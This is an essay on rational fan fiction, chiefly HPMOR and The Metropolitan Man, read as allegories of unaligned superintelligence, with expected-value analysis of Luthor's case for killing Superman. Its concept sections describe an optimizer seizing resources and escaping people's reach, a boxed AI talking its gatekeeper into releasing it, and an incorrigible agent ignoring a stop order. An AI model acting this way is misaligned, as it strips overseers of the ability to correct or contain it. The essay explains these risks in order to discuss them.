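# Superhero and fantasy stories as allegories of unaligned superintelligence

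## The two stories and the ideas they are said to represent

In rational fiction, characters pursue their goals intelligently in a world with consistent rules, and solve problems by reasoning the reader could follow. Much of it is fan fiction, posted free online in chapters, that borrows characters and settings from well-known books, comics and films and makes the characters think harder than they did in the original. In some of these stories, a superhero or a wizard plays the role that a superintelligence plays in essays on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

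The two main cases are Alexander Wales's *The Metropolitan Man* (2014) and Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR, 2010–2015). In the first, Lex Luthor treats Superman as a danger nobody can control. At the end of the second, the dark wizard Voldemort holds captive a boy he believes will end the world. Neither story centres on a computer, and what the authors intended is a separate question. 404 Media, in *New OpenAI CEO Was a Character in a Harry Potter Fanfic*, described HPMOR as "not explicitly about AI alignment or AI safety", though the reporter admitted not having read it. Readers still connect the stories to AI. In 2025, one Goodreads reviewer of *The Metropolitan Man* wrote that it had made her think about AI, and called Superman "a stand-in for anything powerful yet hard to understand".

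Both stories are free to read online. The discussion below gives away both endings, so readers who want to avoid spoilers may prefer to read the stories first.

### Rational fiction and its beginnings

Yudkowsky writes about AI risk and founded LessWrong, a group blog on human rationality. Yudkowsky (2009), *Rationalist Fiction*, discussed the genre by name on LessWrong in March of that year, eleven months before he published the first chapter of HPMOR, its best-known example. LessWrong Wiki's *Rationalist fiction* lists A. E. van Vogt's Null-A novels, Greg Egan's *Distress* and the Salvor Hardin episodes of Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* among his influences. Still, *Rational Fic*, an entry in the fan-written wiki Fanlore, lists HPMOR as the first work of the kind, and the stories that followed mostly took it as their model.

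He began posting HPMOR on FanFiction.Net on 28 February 2010 and wrote 365,000 words in nine months. He slowed down a great deal after chapter 63. The last chapter, number 122, came out on 14 March 2015 and brought the total to about 660,000 words. By early 2017 the story had nearly 33,000 reviews on that site, according to Fanlore's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. The book was also used for recruiting. According to 404 Media, an effective altruism grant fund paid $28,000 in 2019 to give copies to Math Olympiad winners, on the grounds that a substantial number of the movement's leading people had joined through the book.

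Yudkowsky describes the standard he set himself under *More Info* on the story's website. His "Rule of Rationalist Fiction" is that rationality is not magic, so the hero should excel by thinking in ways that readers could in principle adopt. This excludes born geniuses whose gadgets come out of nowhere and schemers whose intricate plots would fail if a reader tried them. His "First Law of Fanfiction" is that a writer who strengthens the protagonist must worsen the protagonist's problems to match: "You can't make Frodo a Jedi without giving Sauron the Death Star."

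The law partly explains why the genre so often pits clever characters against overwhelming power. Yudkowsky's Harry is far cleverer than J. K. Rowling's, so Yudkowsky makes Voldemort far cleverer too. Wales makes Luthor the clever one and sets him against a being he cannot hurt.

Readers later wrote their own definition on r/rational, the genre's forum on Reddit, and a Goodreads reviewer copied it. By that definition, a rational story has intelligent characters who solve problems by using their knowledge and resources creatively. It makes the reasons for their decisions clear, its climax depends on an intelligent solution, and its world follows known rules. "Rationalist" fiction is a narrower term for stories, such as HPMOR, that also dwell on how the characters think and how they try to think better.

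Several of the works that followed HPMOR were openly about AI. In *Friendship Is Optimal* (2012), by the pseudonymous Iceman, a games company builds an AI whose only goal is to satisfy everybody's values "through friendship and ponies". Wales's *Branches on the Tree of Time* (2013) rewrites the *Terminator* films so that the heroes try to fix the faulty goals of Skynet, the military computer, instead of blowing it up. Before turning to Superman, Wales also wrote a piece of fan fiction set inside HPMOR, so he already knew Yudkowsky's book well.

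### Luthor and the alien in Metropolis

Wales published *The Metropolitan Man* between 18 May and 25 July 2014. Fanlore's entry on the story lists it at 80,698 words in 13 chapters, about an eighth the length of HPMOR.

In the comics, Superman comes from the planet Krypton, grows up on Earth and passes as a newspaper reporter named Clark Kent. Lois Lane is his colleague and usually his love interest, and Luthor is his enemy. Wales keeps these characters but removes the comics' assurance that Superman is good. The story is set in 1934, when an alien who looks like a man has begun saving people in Metropolis and asking for nothing in return. He flies, he is enormously strong and fast, he sees through walls and hears what no human could, and nothing anyone has tried can injure him.

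The story mostly follows the point of view of Luthor, a rich and brilliant villain, with some chapters from Lois's. He sets out to learn what the newcomer, Superman, is, what he wants, and whether anything on Earth could stop him. Roughly, Luthor reasons that Superman answers only to his own judgement, and that nobody could stop him if he went mad or decided to rule. The work is harder because the story is set before computers and atomic bombs. Luthor must also hide every step of his research, since Superman might be listening from across the city.

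Lois comes to fear the alien for a more ordinary reason than a theory about the fate of humanity. He is attracted to her, and she has to work out how to refuse a man who can watch her at any hour and could crush her skull if she hurt his feelings, and whether it is safe to be honest with him at all.

Readers disagreed about who was in the right, and they disagreed most about the ending. One review collected by Fanlore praises the story and concludes that Luthor is "still the bad guy", while another is titled "Why does everyone act like Lex is the bad guy?"

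### Harry and Voldemort in the graveyard

Rowling's Harry Potter is an orphan who survived, as a baby, an attack by the dark wizard Voldemort. In Yudkowsky's version, the aunt who raises him has married an Oxford professor, and Harry arrives at Hogwarts, the school for wizards, well versed in science and determined to run experiments on magic. His mentor there, Professor Quirrell, turns out to be Voldemort under another identity. The two think alike because patterns from Voldemort's mind passed into Harry during the attack.

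Voldemort has also heard a prophecy that someone will tear apart the stars and end the world, and he believes it refers to Harry. This matters to him because he intends to live forever and needs a world to live in. He has tied his soul to more than a hundred objects, including the plaque on a Pioneer space probe. So in both stories, the character who sets out to protect humanity from a dangerous being is a murderer with selfish motives.

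Near the end of the book, Voldemort brings Harry to a graveyard. He makes Harry swear an Unbreakable Vow, a magical oath that cannot be broken, with terms meant to keep him from destroying the world. Then he prepares to kill Harry in case the oath is not enough. Harry stands naked with nothing but his wand. Thirty-six of Voldemort's followers, the Death Eaters, have their wands trained on him, and Voldemort floats behind them with a wand in one hand and a gun in the other. They will fire if Harry raises his wand or speaks in anything except Parseltongue, the language of snakes, in which nobody in this version can lie. Voldemort lets him talk because Harry knows secrets that he wants, and he will spare people Harry loves in exchange for them.

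At the end of chapter 113, Yudkowsky stopped the story and set his readers an exam. His notice is preserved in a copy of the text on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data. Readers had 60 hours, until just after midnight in California on 3 March 2015, to post a way for Harry to escape immediate death. If nobody did, the book would get "a shorter and sadder ending". Nobody could come to Harry's rescue, and he could use only abilities the story had already shown him to have. He also could not win Voldemort over to goodness, because "the Dark Lord's utility function cannot be changed by talking to him".

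### The vocabulary of AI safety

The term "utility function", which appears in the scene with the wizards in the graveyard, comes from economics and AI research, where it means a rule that gives every possible outcome a score. An agent that steers the world towards the outcomes it ranks highly, whatever those outcomes are, is an optimizer. A car's satellite navigation is a simple example. If the driver misses a turning or runs into a closed road, it finds another route to the same address. A passenger can be confident of arriving without knowing which streets the car will take. The device finds the way to a hospital exactly as well as it finds the way to a bank that the driver means to rob, so its skill at reaching a destination is no evidence that the destination is a good one.

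A superintelligence's skill is beyond anything a human opponent can follow. A chess program on an ordinary phone shows this within one narrow game. A grandmaster playing against it can predict that he will lose but not how, since if he could foresee its moves he could play as well as it does. Yudkowsky's exam notice calls this "Vinge's Principle", which says that anyone who knows exactly what a smart mind would do must be at least that smart. People trying to contain a superintelligence can therefore close only the escape routes they are able to think of, and it may find others.

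An AI is misaligned, or unaligned, if its goals differ from what its makers, or humanity, would want. Something similar happens when a manager rewards the wrong thing. Suppose a call centre manager wants satisfied customers and pays staff by the number of calls they finish in an hour, because that number seemed to go with satisfaction. The staff learn to hang up on anybody with a complicated problem. Service gets worse as they get better at earning the bonus, even though nobody there wishes the customers any harm.

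That last point also applies to much more powerful agents, though people new to the subject often miss it. A farmer who mows a hay meadow in early summer kills the young hares lying in the grass. He may be fond of hares, but they are in the hay he wants. A powerful optimizer can likewise harm anything its goal leaves out, without being hostile to it. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more land, energy or money and without interference, so the optimizer has a reason to take what others are using and to put itself beyond the reach of people who might object. The call centre's manager will eventually notice the complaints and change the bonus, but people may be as unable to change such an optimizer as the hares are to change the mower.

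Affection for people doesn't remove the danger either, if the power is great enough. Superman likes human beings, as far as anyone in Metropolis can tell, but Luthor worries that a breakdown or bad decision that would be survivable in an ordinary man would be catastrophic in Superman. The prophecy about Harry gives no motive, so he could end the world by accident.

One response to a dangerous mind is boxing, which means confining it and leaving it few channels through which to act or speak. A boxed mind that can still talk may persuade its gatekeeper, the person who talks to it and can decide whether to release it, to let it out. Cutting off all communication would remove that risk, but also any chance of learning something from the mind. Voldemort faces the same choice with Harry in the graveyard. He wants Harry's secrets, so he leaves him a way to speak.

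The other response is to want a mind that doesn't need locking up. Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to accept correction, modification or shutdown by those responsible for it, without resisting or manipulating them. If a homeowner phones a builder who is halfway through knocking down a wall and tells him to stop, a corrigible builder stops, though he may say that he thinks the owner is making a mistake. An incorrigible builder ignores the call, or claims that the ceiling will fall in unless he finishes.

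An optimizer has no automatic reason to behave like the first builder. If its only goal is to get the wall down, the phone call is one more obstacle. Corrigibility is valuable because it doesn't require the agent to have the right goals already. A builder who has misread the plans does limited damage as long as he answers the phone. No cell in Metropolis would hold Superman, and nobody there has authority over him. If someone asked him to stop, he would decide whether to do so.

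## Whether the authors meant their stories to be about AI

Many readers of J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings* thought the Ring stood for the atomic bomb. In his foreword to the second edition, written in the mid-1960s, Tolkien told them they were confusing allegory with what he called applicability. He attributed allegory to "the purposed domination of the author", who decides what each thing stands for and means the reader to find it. He attributed applicability to "the freedom of the reader", who may notice that a story fits something in their own life or time, whether or not the author thought of it.

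Tolkien also pointed to the plot, writing that if the Second World War had been his model, Sauron's enemies would have seized the Ring and used it against him. The plot of an allegory has to follow its real subject, so a reader can test a proposed allegory by working out what the subject would require and checking whether it happens in the story.

That check is useful for Yudkowsky and Wales because their knowledge of AI risk is only weak evidence that they meant their stories to be about it. Both men knew the arguments well before they wrote these stories. But someone who thinks about dangerous minds all day will probably write characters who worry about them in similar ways, even in a book he means to be about something else.

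### What Yudkowsky told his readers

In 2010, while Yudkowsky was still posting the early chapters of HPMOR, he said he had removed a mention of FAI from another person's post at the head of a LessWrong discussion of the book. FAI stands for Friendly AI, his early name for a superintelligence whose goals are good for humanity. He wrote that he felt "fairly strongly about not mixing that into the fic", and that if people on the site couldn't shut up about Friendly AI while talking about Harry Potter, they might have a problem.

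This statement is usually taken to be about the book, but at least half of it is about discussion etiquette. Yudkowsky had co-founded an institute that worked on AI risk. On another fan forum, a hostile reader was calling the story a thinly veiled commercial for his blog and institute. He had good reason to keep the subject out of the discussion, whatever he was planning for the plot.

Yudkowsky came back to the question in the spring of 2012. *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality discussion thread, part 13* (bogdanb, 2012) opened the LessWrong discussion of chapter 81 on 27 March, and a thread on chapter 82 followed. There he denied that he had put AI into the story in disguise. One reader thanked him for clearing up the doubt and said the answer ruled out the reader's own secret theory, that magic in the book came from a failed attempt at Friendly AI.

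Yudkowsky was more careful about the chapters he hadn't written yet. He wrote that he had no intention "at this time" of using AI allegories in them, but he didn't want "to make it a blanket prohibition" in case he found a metaphor that, improbably, wasn't awful. Another reader remembered him saying that nothing in HPMOR was an allegory for AI. The reader couldn't give a source, but remembered the statement clearly because it had surprised him. If he was thinking of this comment, he had forgotten that it left open the possibility for later chapters.

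Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have shared Tolkien's general dislike of allegory. In chapter 81, a wizards' court condemns Harry's friend Hermione for attempted murder. When a reader compared her to a defendant in a real murder case, someone who was apparently Yudkowsky replied that the trial was also an allegory for people imprisoned for using marijuana, and for the public response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. He explained that the book would have to be three times as long if each event stood for only one insanity. So he was willing to give a scene several real-world meanings, though he specifically disowned AI as a meaning.

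### The readers who looked for an AI anyway

Readers kept looking for an AI allegory and argued about it at length in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality discussion thread, part 9* (2011), which opened in September of that year, when chapter 77 was the latest. One reader argued that the story could end only one way. He thought the powerful wizards represented AIs and that Harry was becoming the one that would rule the rest. Yudkowsky believed that an AI would go wrong unless its design provably constrained it, and nobody could redesign Harry from the ground up. The reader concluded that, for the story to be consistent with Yudkowsky's writing about AI, Harry would have to destroy the world unless he died or gave up his power first.

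A second reader thought Harry stood for somebody who creates an AI. He said the story would have ended in chapter 1 if Harry had been the AI. He also thought Yudkowsky would rather dip his arm in a vat of acid than suggest that an AI would behave like a well-meaning child who learns moral lessons from the people he loves during a slow rise to power. Tolkien made the same kind of argument from plot. Yudkowsky's essays describe machines that may become very powerful very quickly and have no particular reason to absorb human morality, whereas a school story gives its hero seven years with friends and teachers.

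The first reader replied that Harry was slow because he had to think at human speed, and that nothing in Yudkowsky's views ruled out an AI that was kind for a while. He also pointed out that Harry wasn't creating anything like an AI, so it was odd to call him an AI's creator.

Someone else thought Harry represented neither. They argued that he was the hero of a rationalist story, with a fairly ordinary human psychology that Yudkowsky had exaggerated because "stories have to shout". They thought the danger he posed was the danger of power in general.

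The people who wanted Harry to be an AI had some support in the text. In a chapter published shortly before the argument, frightened characters compare Harry to an all-powerful summoned being that knows nothing about how humans work and has to be taught not to eat people. Hermione agrees that the comparison somewhat fits. It resembles the worry about an optimizer whose goal leaves out something every human takes for granted.

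But the characters who say this are exaggerating, and Harry already knows that he shouldn't eat people. The joke also works for readers who have met a very clever eleven-year-old or read stories about summoned demons, which are much older than computers. It shows that Yudkowsky saw the resemblance between Harry and an inhuman mind, but it's weaker evidence that he had built the character around that resemblance.

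The same thread shows how far a reader's freedom can go. One participant compared Harry to Paul Atreides, the hero of Frank Herbert's *Dune*, who foresees a terrible holy war in his own name and keeps looking for a way to remain a hero without causing it. He thought both should have been trying to make the terrible future as unlikely as possible, but were instead trying to avoid it narrowly. Another participant copied out the paragraph with Yudkowsky in place of Harry and an unfriendly AI in place of the terrible future, and concluded that this was why he opposed all AI research. The first participant had been writing about Harry, not AI, but the comparison held up well enough for people to argue about it.

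Readers who thought the book was secretly about AI also made predictions, and most of these failed. *Methods of Rationality predictions*, a list on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, includes the guesses that Harry would use magic to create a superintelligent AI, and that it wouldn't be Friendly and would kill many people or everyone. Harry never creates one. In the chapter 82 thread, a reader insisted that nobody had tampered with Hermione's memory and that somebody had talked her into murder, as a boxed AI might persuade its gatekeeper to release it. In fact the villain had given her a false memory. The reader who said Harry must destroy the world was also wrong, but had noticed something important, because the ending depends on whether anyone can constrain him.

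In *HPMOR*, a 2025 interview about the book's characters, plot and magic, Yudkowsky told Gretta that readers had often found "completely valid alternative interpretations" that he had not intended, because he was only thinking of his own. Some concluded, for instance, that Professor Quirrell was Harry travelling back from the future. Harry and Quirrell feel a sense of doom when they are close together, and in nearby chapters Harry reflects that matter moving backwards in time would look like antimatter and explode when it touched ordinary matter. Yudkowsky agreed that the clues fitted this theory, though he had put them there by accident.

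Yudkowsky also gave Gretta an account of where magic comes from, and it doesn't involve AI. In chapter 25, Harry guesses that the people of Atlantis built a source of magic and told it to obey certain words, which had encouraged readers to think of a machine. Yudkowsky said Harry was supposed to see that this was wrong, because a spell like "Wingardium Leviosa" is in mangled Latin, and Atlantis fell thousands of years before anyone could have spoken it. In Yudkowsky's explanation, the universe was magical from the start, and the laws of physics are a spell that keeps destructive magic in check. When magic leaks through and civilisation comes close to ruin, powerful wizards impose another restriction. A reader who worries about dangerous technology could easily apply this history to AI, but could also apply it to nuclear weapons.

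### The Mirror and the box

The best evidence that Yudkowsky meant something about AI comes from the last chapters, which he published in February and March 2015. In Rowling's first book, Harry finds a magic mirror that shows people what they most want. The inscription on its frame, read backwards, says that it shows "not your face but your heart's desire". In chapter 109 of HPMOR, Yudkowsky changes the end of the backwards inscription from "your heart's desire" to "your coherent extrapolated volition".

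In 2004, Yudkowsky published a proposal called coherent extrapolated volition for what a superintelligence should be built to do. Simply obeying people would be dangerous, because people often ask for things that won't get them what they want. He gives the example of a man who must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The man asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there. A friend who knows that the man wants the diamond, and that it's in box B, should give him box B.

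Extrapolating somebody's volition means working out what he would want in this way for much larger questions. Yudkowsky described it as what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The machine would do this for all of humanity, acting where the resulting wishes agreed, or cohered, and holding back where they conflicted. He was describing the goal and didn't claim to know how to program it.

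A reader who had never heard of any of this could still follow the plot. Voldemort takes Harry to the Mirror because Dumbledore, the headmaster, has hidden the Philosopher's Stone inside it, and the Stone can make magical transformations permanent. Voldemort enchants himself into believing that he is Dumbledore, hoping to get the Stone from the Mirror. The real Dumbledore then appears in the glass and springs a trap that will remove from time whatever the Mirror reflects. Voldemort leaves Harry exposed to it, so Dumbledore turns the trap on himself and ends up, as Yudkowsky put it to Gretta, "sealed inside the mirror". Voldemort gets the Stone. The plot never requires the Mirror to work out what anybody would want if they were wiser, so the inscription might be only a joke for people who had read the 2004 proposal.

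The legend of the Mirror is harder to dismiss. Before they reach for the Stone, Quirrell tells Harry that some Atlanteans foresaw the end of their world and tried to build a powerful device to prevent it. The device was meant to grant wishes using unlimited magic, but the much harder part was preventing the disasters that any sane person would expect to follow. Nearly everyone else in Atlantis thought the project worthy but put other things first. The few people working on it ran out of time, and Atlantis was destroyed.

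This is very close to how Yudkowsky described his own work. He thought that a superintelligence could grant nearly any wish, that making it safe was much harder than making it powerful, and that far too few people were trying. He put the legend in the same chapter as the name of his proposal for solving the problem. It's hard to believe this was an accident, though the antimatter was one.

Whether to call it an allegory is less clear. A reader who heard about Yudkowsky's denial suggested taking it in the same spirit as C. S. Lewis's claim that Aslan, the lion in his Narnia books, wasn't an allegory of Jesus. Lewis considered the Giant Despair in *The Pilgrim's Progress* an allegory because he is a giant who stands for an emotion, whereas Aslan was supposed to be what Christ might actually be like if a world like Narnia existed. The Mirror is more like Aslan, because it is an unfinished attempt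 to build a machine that follows humanity's extrapolated wishes, rather than a symbol of one. Its makers had magic instead of computers.

Four chapters later, Yudkowsky included another reference. In the notice that asked readers to find a way to save Harry from Voldemort, he warned that they couldn't just propose that Harry persuade Voldemort "to let him out of the box" without saying how. Harry is standing in an open graveyard, so the phrase isn't literal. It comes from discussions of AI boxing, which means keeping an AI confined. Years earlier, Yudkowsky had played the AI in role-playing experiments on whether it could talk its way out. In that sentence, at least, he was thinking of Harry as the AI and Voldemort as its gatekeeper.

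His earlier denials don't count for much against these passages. His 2010 comment was partly a request to change the subject, and in 2012 he explicitly kept the right to use an AI metaphor later if he found a good one. The 2012 denial doesn't necessarily cover the ending, even though he already knew how the book would end. He told Gretta that he had written some later scenes line by line long before he published them, but he also described rewriting those scenes when he got to them and adding whole plots that weren't in his outline. The Mirror had to be in the book in some form, since it was in Rowling's, and he could have changed its inscription at any time.

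When he told Gretta something about Voldemort's past love life that isn't in the story, he said that it "doesn't become real until the story proves it". The same principle seems fair here. A forum comment about chapters he hadn't yet written is weaker evidence of what he meant than what he then put in them. His silence about AI in the 2025 interview is very weak evidence, since Gretta didn't ask about it.

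HPMOR as a whole is not an allegory of AI. For most of the story, readers came up with the comparison between Harry and a superintelligence themselves, and when they used it to predict the plot, they usually predicted it wrongly. In the ending, however, Yudkowsky deliberately put the problem of building a safe superintelligence into the legend of the Mirror, and he had the boxed AI in mind when he wrote about Harry in the graveyard.

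### Wales and his Superman

If Wales has said whether he meant Superman to represent an AI, the statement isn't well known. Readers have to rely on the story itself, his other writing from that time, and people who worked with the story.

A listener asked Eneasz Brodski, who produced audiobooks of both HPMOR and *The Metropolitan Man*, why Luthor never wonders where Superman gets his energy. Brodski guessed that the question just didn't interest Wales. He wrote that the story was very much about "the ethics of god-powers", meaning what a person should do with such powers, whether others should fight somebody who has them, and what they may do to him in the process. He also mentioned having to weigh the risk that Superman might wipe out humanity against the good he does.

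People often ask that last question about AI, but Brodski didn't mention AI, even though he must have known that many of his listeners had come from HPMOR. He chose "Handlebars" by the band Flobots as the theme music. In the song, a boy who boasts about riding his bicycle with no hands grows up to boast that he could end the world. Brodski let listeners decide whether it was about Luthor or Superman. His reading is a producer's opinion, and he called it speculation, but it describes the text sensibly.

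The strongest reason to suspect that Wales had AI in mind is his *Terminator* story from the year before, which shows that he understood the problem. But it also shows that when he wanted to write about AI, he put in a computer. *The Metropolitan Man* has nothing like the Mirror's inscription, which uses a technical term from AI safety in a world that has no use for it.

The plot doesn't follow the AI problem very closely either. Nobody in Metropolis made Superman, so nobody there could have made him better, and the question of how to give a powerful mind the right goals never comes up in the form AI researchers face. Lois's fear of turning Superman down would be strange in an allegory of AI, but it makes sense in a story about one person having far too much power over another.

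Wales was most likely writing about unchecked power, with a good knowledge of AI risk in the background. Unless he says otherwise, Superman's likeness to a superintelligence is a very good example of applicability.

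## Luthor's argument for killing Superman

Luthor argues that nobody could stop Superman if he went rogue, so even a slim chance of it has to be weighed against "the total destruction of humanity". For example, if the odds are "a thousand to one that he'll kill us all", the result is "an average of two million dead". Luthor doesn't claim that Superman is evil or will probably become so. Fans have copied the main lines of the argument onto the story's page on TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling devices.

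About two billion people were alive in the early 1930s, so a one-in-a-thousand chance that Superman kills everyone works out to two million deaths on average. This average is an expected value, calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. *Batman's Wager* (2016), an essay on the pop-culture site Overthinking It, gives the example of a coin that pays $2 for heads and $1 for tails. A toss is worth $1.50 on average, although no toss pays $1.50. Similarly, Luthor thinks Superman will probably kill nobody and might kill everyone, not that he will kill two million people.

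Luthor argues roughly that Superman could kill everybody, and nobody could stop him. Superman's good deeds make this unlikely but can't rule it out, and the loss would be so large that even a small chance of it outweighs the good he does in the meantime. Luthor concludes that the world is better off, on average, without Superman.

Luthor also needs something that isn't in the sum, which is that trying to kill Superman won't itself bring on the catastrophe.

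### Lives saved against lives at risk

Luthor doesn't say whether his odds are for this year or for all time, and the difference matters a good deal. Suppose that two billion people are alive, and that Superman saves 10,000 people a year who would otherwise have died. If the chance that he kills everyone in a given year is p, the expected number of deaths that year is p times two billion, which equals 10,000 when p is 1 in 200,000. Superman saves more people on average than he kills only if the yearly chance is lower than that.

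If Luthor's one in a thousand is a yearly chance, Superman causes an expected two million deaths a year, far more than the 10,000 lives he saves. If it's the chance over Superman's whole career, he could offset those expected deaths by saving 10,000 people a year for two hundred years.

Given these numbers, anyone defending Superman has to be extremely confident in him. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander wrote on his blog, Slate Star Codex, that claiming a one in a million chance of being wrong means expecting one error in a million statements of the same kind. He supposed that about twenty-five statements would fit on a page, so a defender of Superman would have to fill 8,000 pages with claims as safe as "this man won't kill everybody this year" and get only one of them wrong. Most people couldn't honestly claim to be that reliable about their own relatives, let alone about an alien who arrived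 recently.

That helps Luthor less than it seems to, because a chance isn't large just because people can't be sure it's tiny. Astronomers can estimate how often big asteroids hit the Earth by counting craters on the Moon, but there is no similar record for Superman. There has only ever been one, and so far he hasn't killed everyone. The true figure could be one in a hundred or one in ten million. Luthor's own sentence begins with "if", and he picked a round number to show how the sum works, so it would be a mistake to treat two million dead as a finding.

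One Goodreads reviewer thought that, instead of killing Superman, it might have been better to direct his efforts so that he saved more lives than "the expected loss from his existence". If Luthor's odds are treated as yearly, Superman would have to save more than two million lives a year. That is a lot, but he spends much of his time on bank robbers, and someone with his strength and speed could instead move grain to famines or dig sewers for cities that have none. Another reviewer on the same page asks whether he should do manual labour instead of fighting petty crime.

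The reviewer who proposed this doubted that it would be enough when the future of humanity is at stake, because extinction would also prevent future people from being born. Someone who counts a hundred billion future people among the losses would need the yearly chance of extinction to be below 1 in 10 million for 10,000 rescues a year to justify the risk. The result therefore depends heavily on whether people who don't exist yet count, and philosophers disagree about that.

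### Batman's one per cent

Two years after Wales finished his story, Batman made a similar argument in the film *Batman v Superman: Dawn of Justice* (2016). When his butler, Alfred, asks why he wants kryptonite, the mineral that can hurt Superman, Batman replies that Superman could wipe out the human race, and that if there is "even a one percent chance that he is our enemy", then "we have to take it as an absolute certainty". Overthinking It traces the speech to Dick Cheney, the former American vice president, who said much the same about the chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon.

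Luthor's version is better because he doesn't exaggerate a small chance. Batman doesn't need to exaggerate it either. The economist Bryan Caplan, on the economics site Econlib (2016), calculated that a one per cent chance of losing seven billion people equals an average loss of 70 million, so killing one man saves 69,999,999 lives on average. Even if the operation cost $7 billion, he added, that money could otherwise have saved only about a thousand lives.

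Rounding one per cent up to certainty leads to contradictions when there are other one per cent chances to consider. Superman might save the world, and an attack on him might provoke him into destroying it. If Batman must treat every such possibility as certain, he must be certain both that Superman will destroy the world and that Superman will save it, and he must conclude that he should both attack Superman and leave him alone.

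Caplan argued that a 1.1% chance that Superman will one day save the world justifies living with a 1% chance that he'll destroy it. The film's plot supports his argument. As Overthinking It points out, the monster Doomsday appears almost as soon as the fight with Batman ends, and the heroes need Superman to kill it.

As far as anyone in Metropolis knows in 1934, there is no Doomsday. But in the real world, a war that began five years later killed about sixty million people. If Wales's world was heading for the same war, a one in thirty chance that Superman would prevent it would save two million lives in expectation, which equals Luthor's whole estimate of the danger. Luthor couldn't have known the date, but he had lived through the previous war, so he had reason to give some weight to the chance that Superman would prevent another.

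Overthinking It compares Batman's speech with Pascal's Wager. The seventeenth-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet on God's existence, because they would gain an infinite reward if he existed and lose almost nothing if he didn't. One standard reply is that there might instead be a god who punishes people for believing in Pascal's, so believing could also bring an infinite loss. The essay concludes that "you can't cheat the decision making process" by pointing to one terrible possibility and ignoring the rest.

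Yudkowsky invented a finite version of this problem in 2007 and called it Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people if he doesn't get it. He is almost certainly lying, but however small a chance his victim assigns to the threat, he can name a number of people so large that paying has the higher expected value. Somebody who always maximized expected value would pay him, and then pay the next stranger who made such a threat. Most people who hear about it conclude that something is wrong with the reasoning, but they don't agree on what.

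Luthor's argument differs from Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises a payoff large enough to outweigh any doubt, at least while Luthor counts only the living. At most two billion lives are at stake, so a low enough chance of disaster would defeat his argument, but one in a thousand isn't low compared with other risks people insure against. The mugger also offers no evidence beyond his word, whereas half of Metropolis has seen Superman fly. The objection gets stronger if Luthor counts future generations, because he can then keep adding centuries until almost any suspicion justifies killing Superman.

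*One Bad Second* (2025), an essay on a personal blog, makes the related complaint that the calculation would condemn far too many people. Batman is traumatised and heavily armed, so by the same reasoning he should be executed, along with the Joker, the Riddler and Luthor. This objection works against Batman's version of the argument, but Luthor could partly answer it by saying that his argument is about someone nobody can stop, whereas enough police could arrest Batman, and Batman can't kill two billion people.

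Outside comics, though, a few people come close to that description, since several heads of state command enough nuclear weapons to kill hundreds of millions. Hardly anyone concludes that somebody should assassinate them all as a precaution, partly because murder is wrong and partly because the attempt could start the war it was supposed to prevent.

### What a failed attack would do

Caplan thought Batman's worst mistake was never asking what would lead someone as nice as Superman to destroy mankind. The most credible answer is that mankind tried to destroy him first.

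A little algebra shows how much this matters. Let P be the chance of catastrophe if people leave Superman alone. Let q be the chance that an attack kills him, and r the chance that a failed attack provokes him into the catastrophe. If the attack succeeds, the danger is over. If it fails, he turns on humanity with probability r, and otherwise people are back where they started, with a chance P that he turns later for some other reason. So the risk after deciding to attack is:

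(1 − q)(r + (1 − r)P)

If P is Batman's 1% and r is, again purely for illustration, 50%, the second bracket is 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.01) = 0.505. Leaving Superman alone carries a risk of 0.01, so attacking lowers the risk only if (1 − q) × 0.505 is less than 0.01, which requires q to be above about 98%. Even an attack with a 90% chance of success would raise the risk from 1% to about 5%.

Other guesses give other thresholds:

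| Risk if people leave him alone (P) | Chance that failure provokes him (r) | Success rate an attack must exceed (q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 50% | 98% |
| 1% | 10% | 91% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 50% | 82% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% |

Luthor claims only a slim chance of catastrophe, which is a poor reason for a risky attack. The smaller the danger, the surer the attacker has to be that he won't make it worse. Someone who thought Superman had an even chance of killing everyone could reasonably try a plan that usually fails. But if the chance is one in a thousand, as Luthor claims, and r is 50%, even a plan that fails once in a hundred tries is too dangerous.

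Luthor behaves as if he understands this. According to TV Tropes, he sets himself up as Superman's biggest supporter and even tries to stop a crime boss, Willie Calhoun, from harassing him. An attacker raises q by hiding his preparations until he has a weapon that works, and he may also lower r if Superman wouldn't know whom to blame. It is doubtful that Luthor gets q above 98%. He does kill Superman, but a reviewer quoted by Fanlore thought he did it "by being very lucky" and that a million things could have gone differently.

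Waiting also adds risk, but only a little. At one in a thousand per year, a year's delay adds a tenth of a percentage point. If the year's research raises q from 90% to 95%, with P and r as in the first example, the risk of attacking falls by about two and a half points. That risk would still be too high to justify the attack, so the right decision would be to keep waiting.

Some of Caplan's readers would keep the weapon but not use it. One commented that Batman's logic doesn't justify destroying Superman but does justify having the ability to, because intentions can change quickly. Another replied that Superman might find out and see the weapon itself as a hostile act, or that somebody worse might steal it. In the comics, the villain Ra's al Ghul steals Batman's secret plans for defeating his fellow heroes and uses them. A third reader recalled the gentler ending of the animated film *Justice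 League: Doom*, in which Superman gives Batman a kryptonite bullet to look after, having learned that Batman's plans nearly killed him.

That Superman has a very low r, and his case suggests a problem with treating P and r as separate numbers. A failed assassination might make him angry with the assassin without making him want to kill everybody else. He is unlikely to end the world if he is as good as he seems, and may end it if he is secretly a monster, whether or not anyone attacks him. A failed attack would then change very little, so even an attempt that will probably fail lowers the risk. But the attacker would be relying on Superman's goodness to make it safe to try to kill him, and if the attack succeeded, there would be a 99% chance, at Batman's odds, that it had killed someone who was never going to hurt anyone.

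Caplan preferred to work on P. He thought the common-sense policy was to "bend over backward" to keep Superman on humanity's side. Edan Maor, a commenter who linked to *The Metropolitan Man*, answered that kindness can't prevent every danger. He had read that one in three old people in the United States die with Alzheimer's disease, and suggested that Superman might develop something similar while keeping all his strength. Maor's example is probably the best reason to worry about a Superman of excellent character, and Luthor would have decades to prepare for it.

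### One man deciding for everyone

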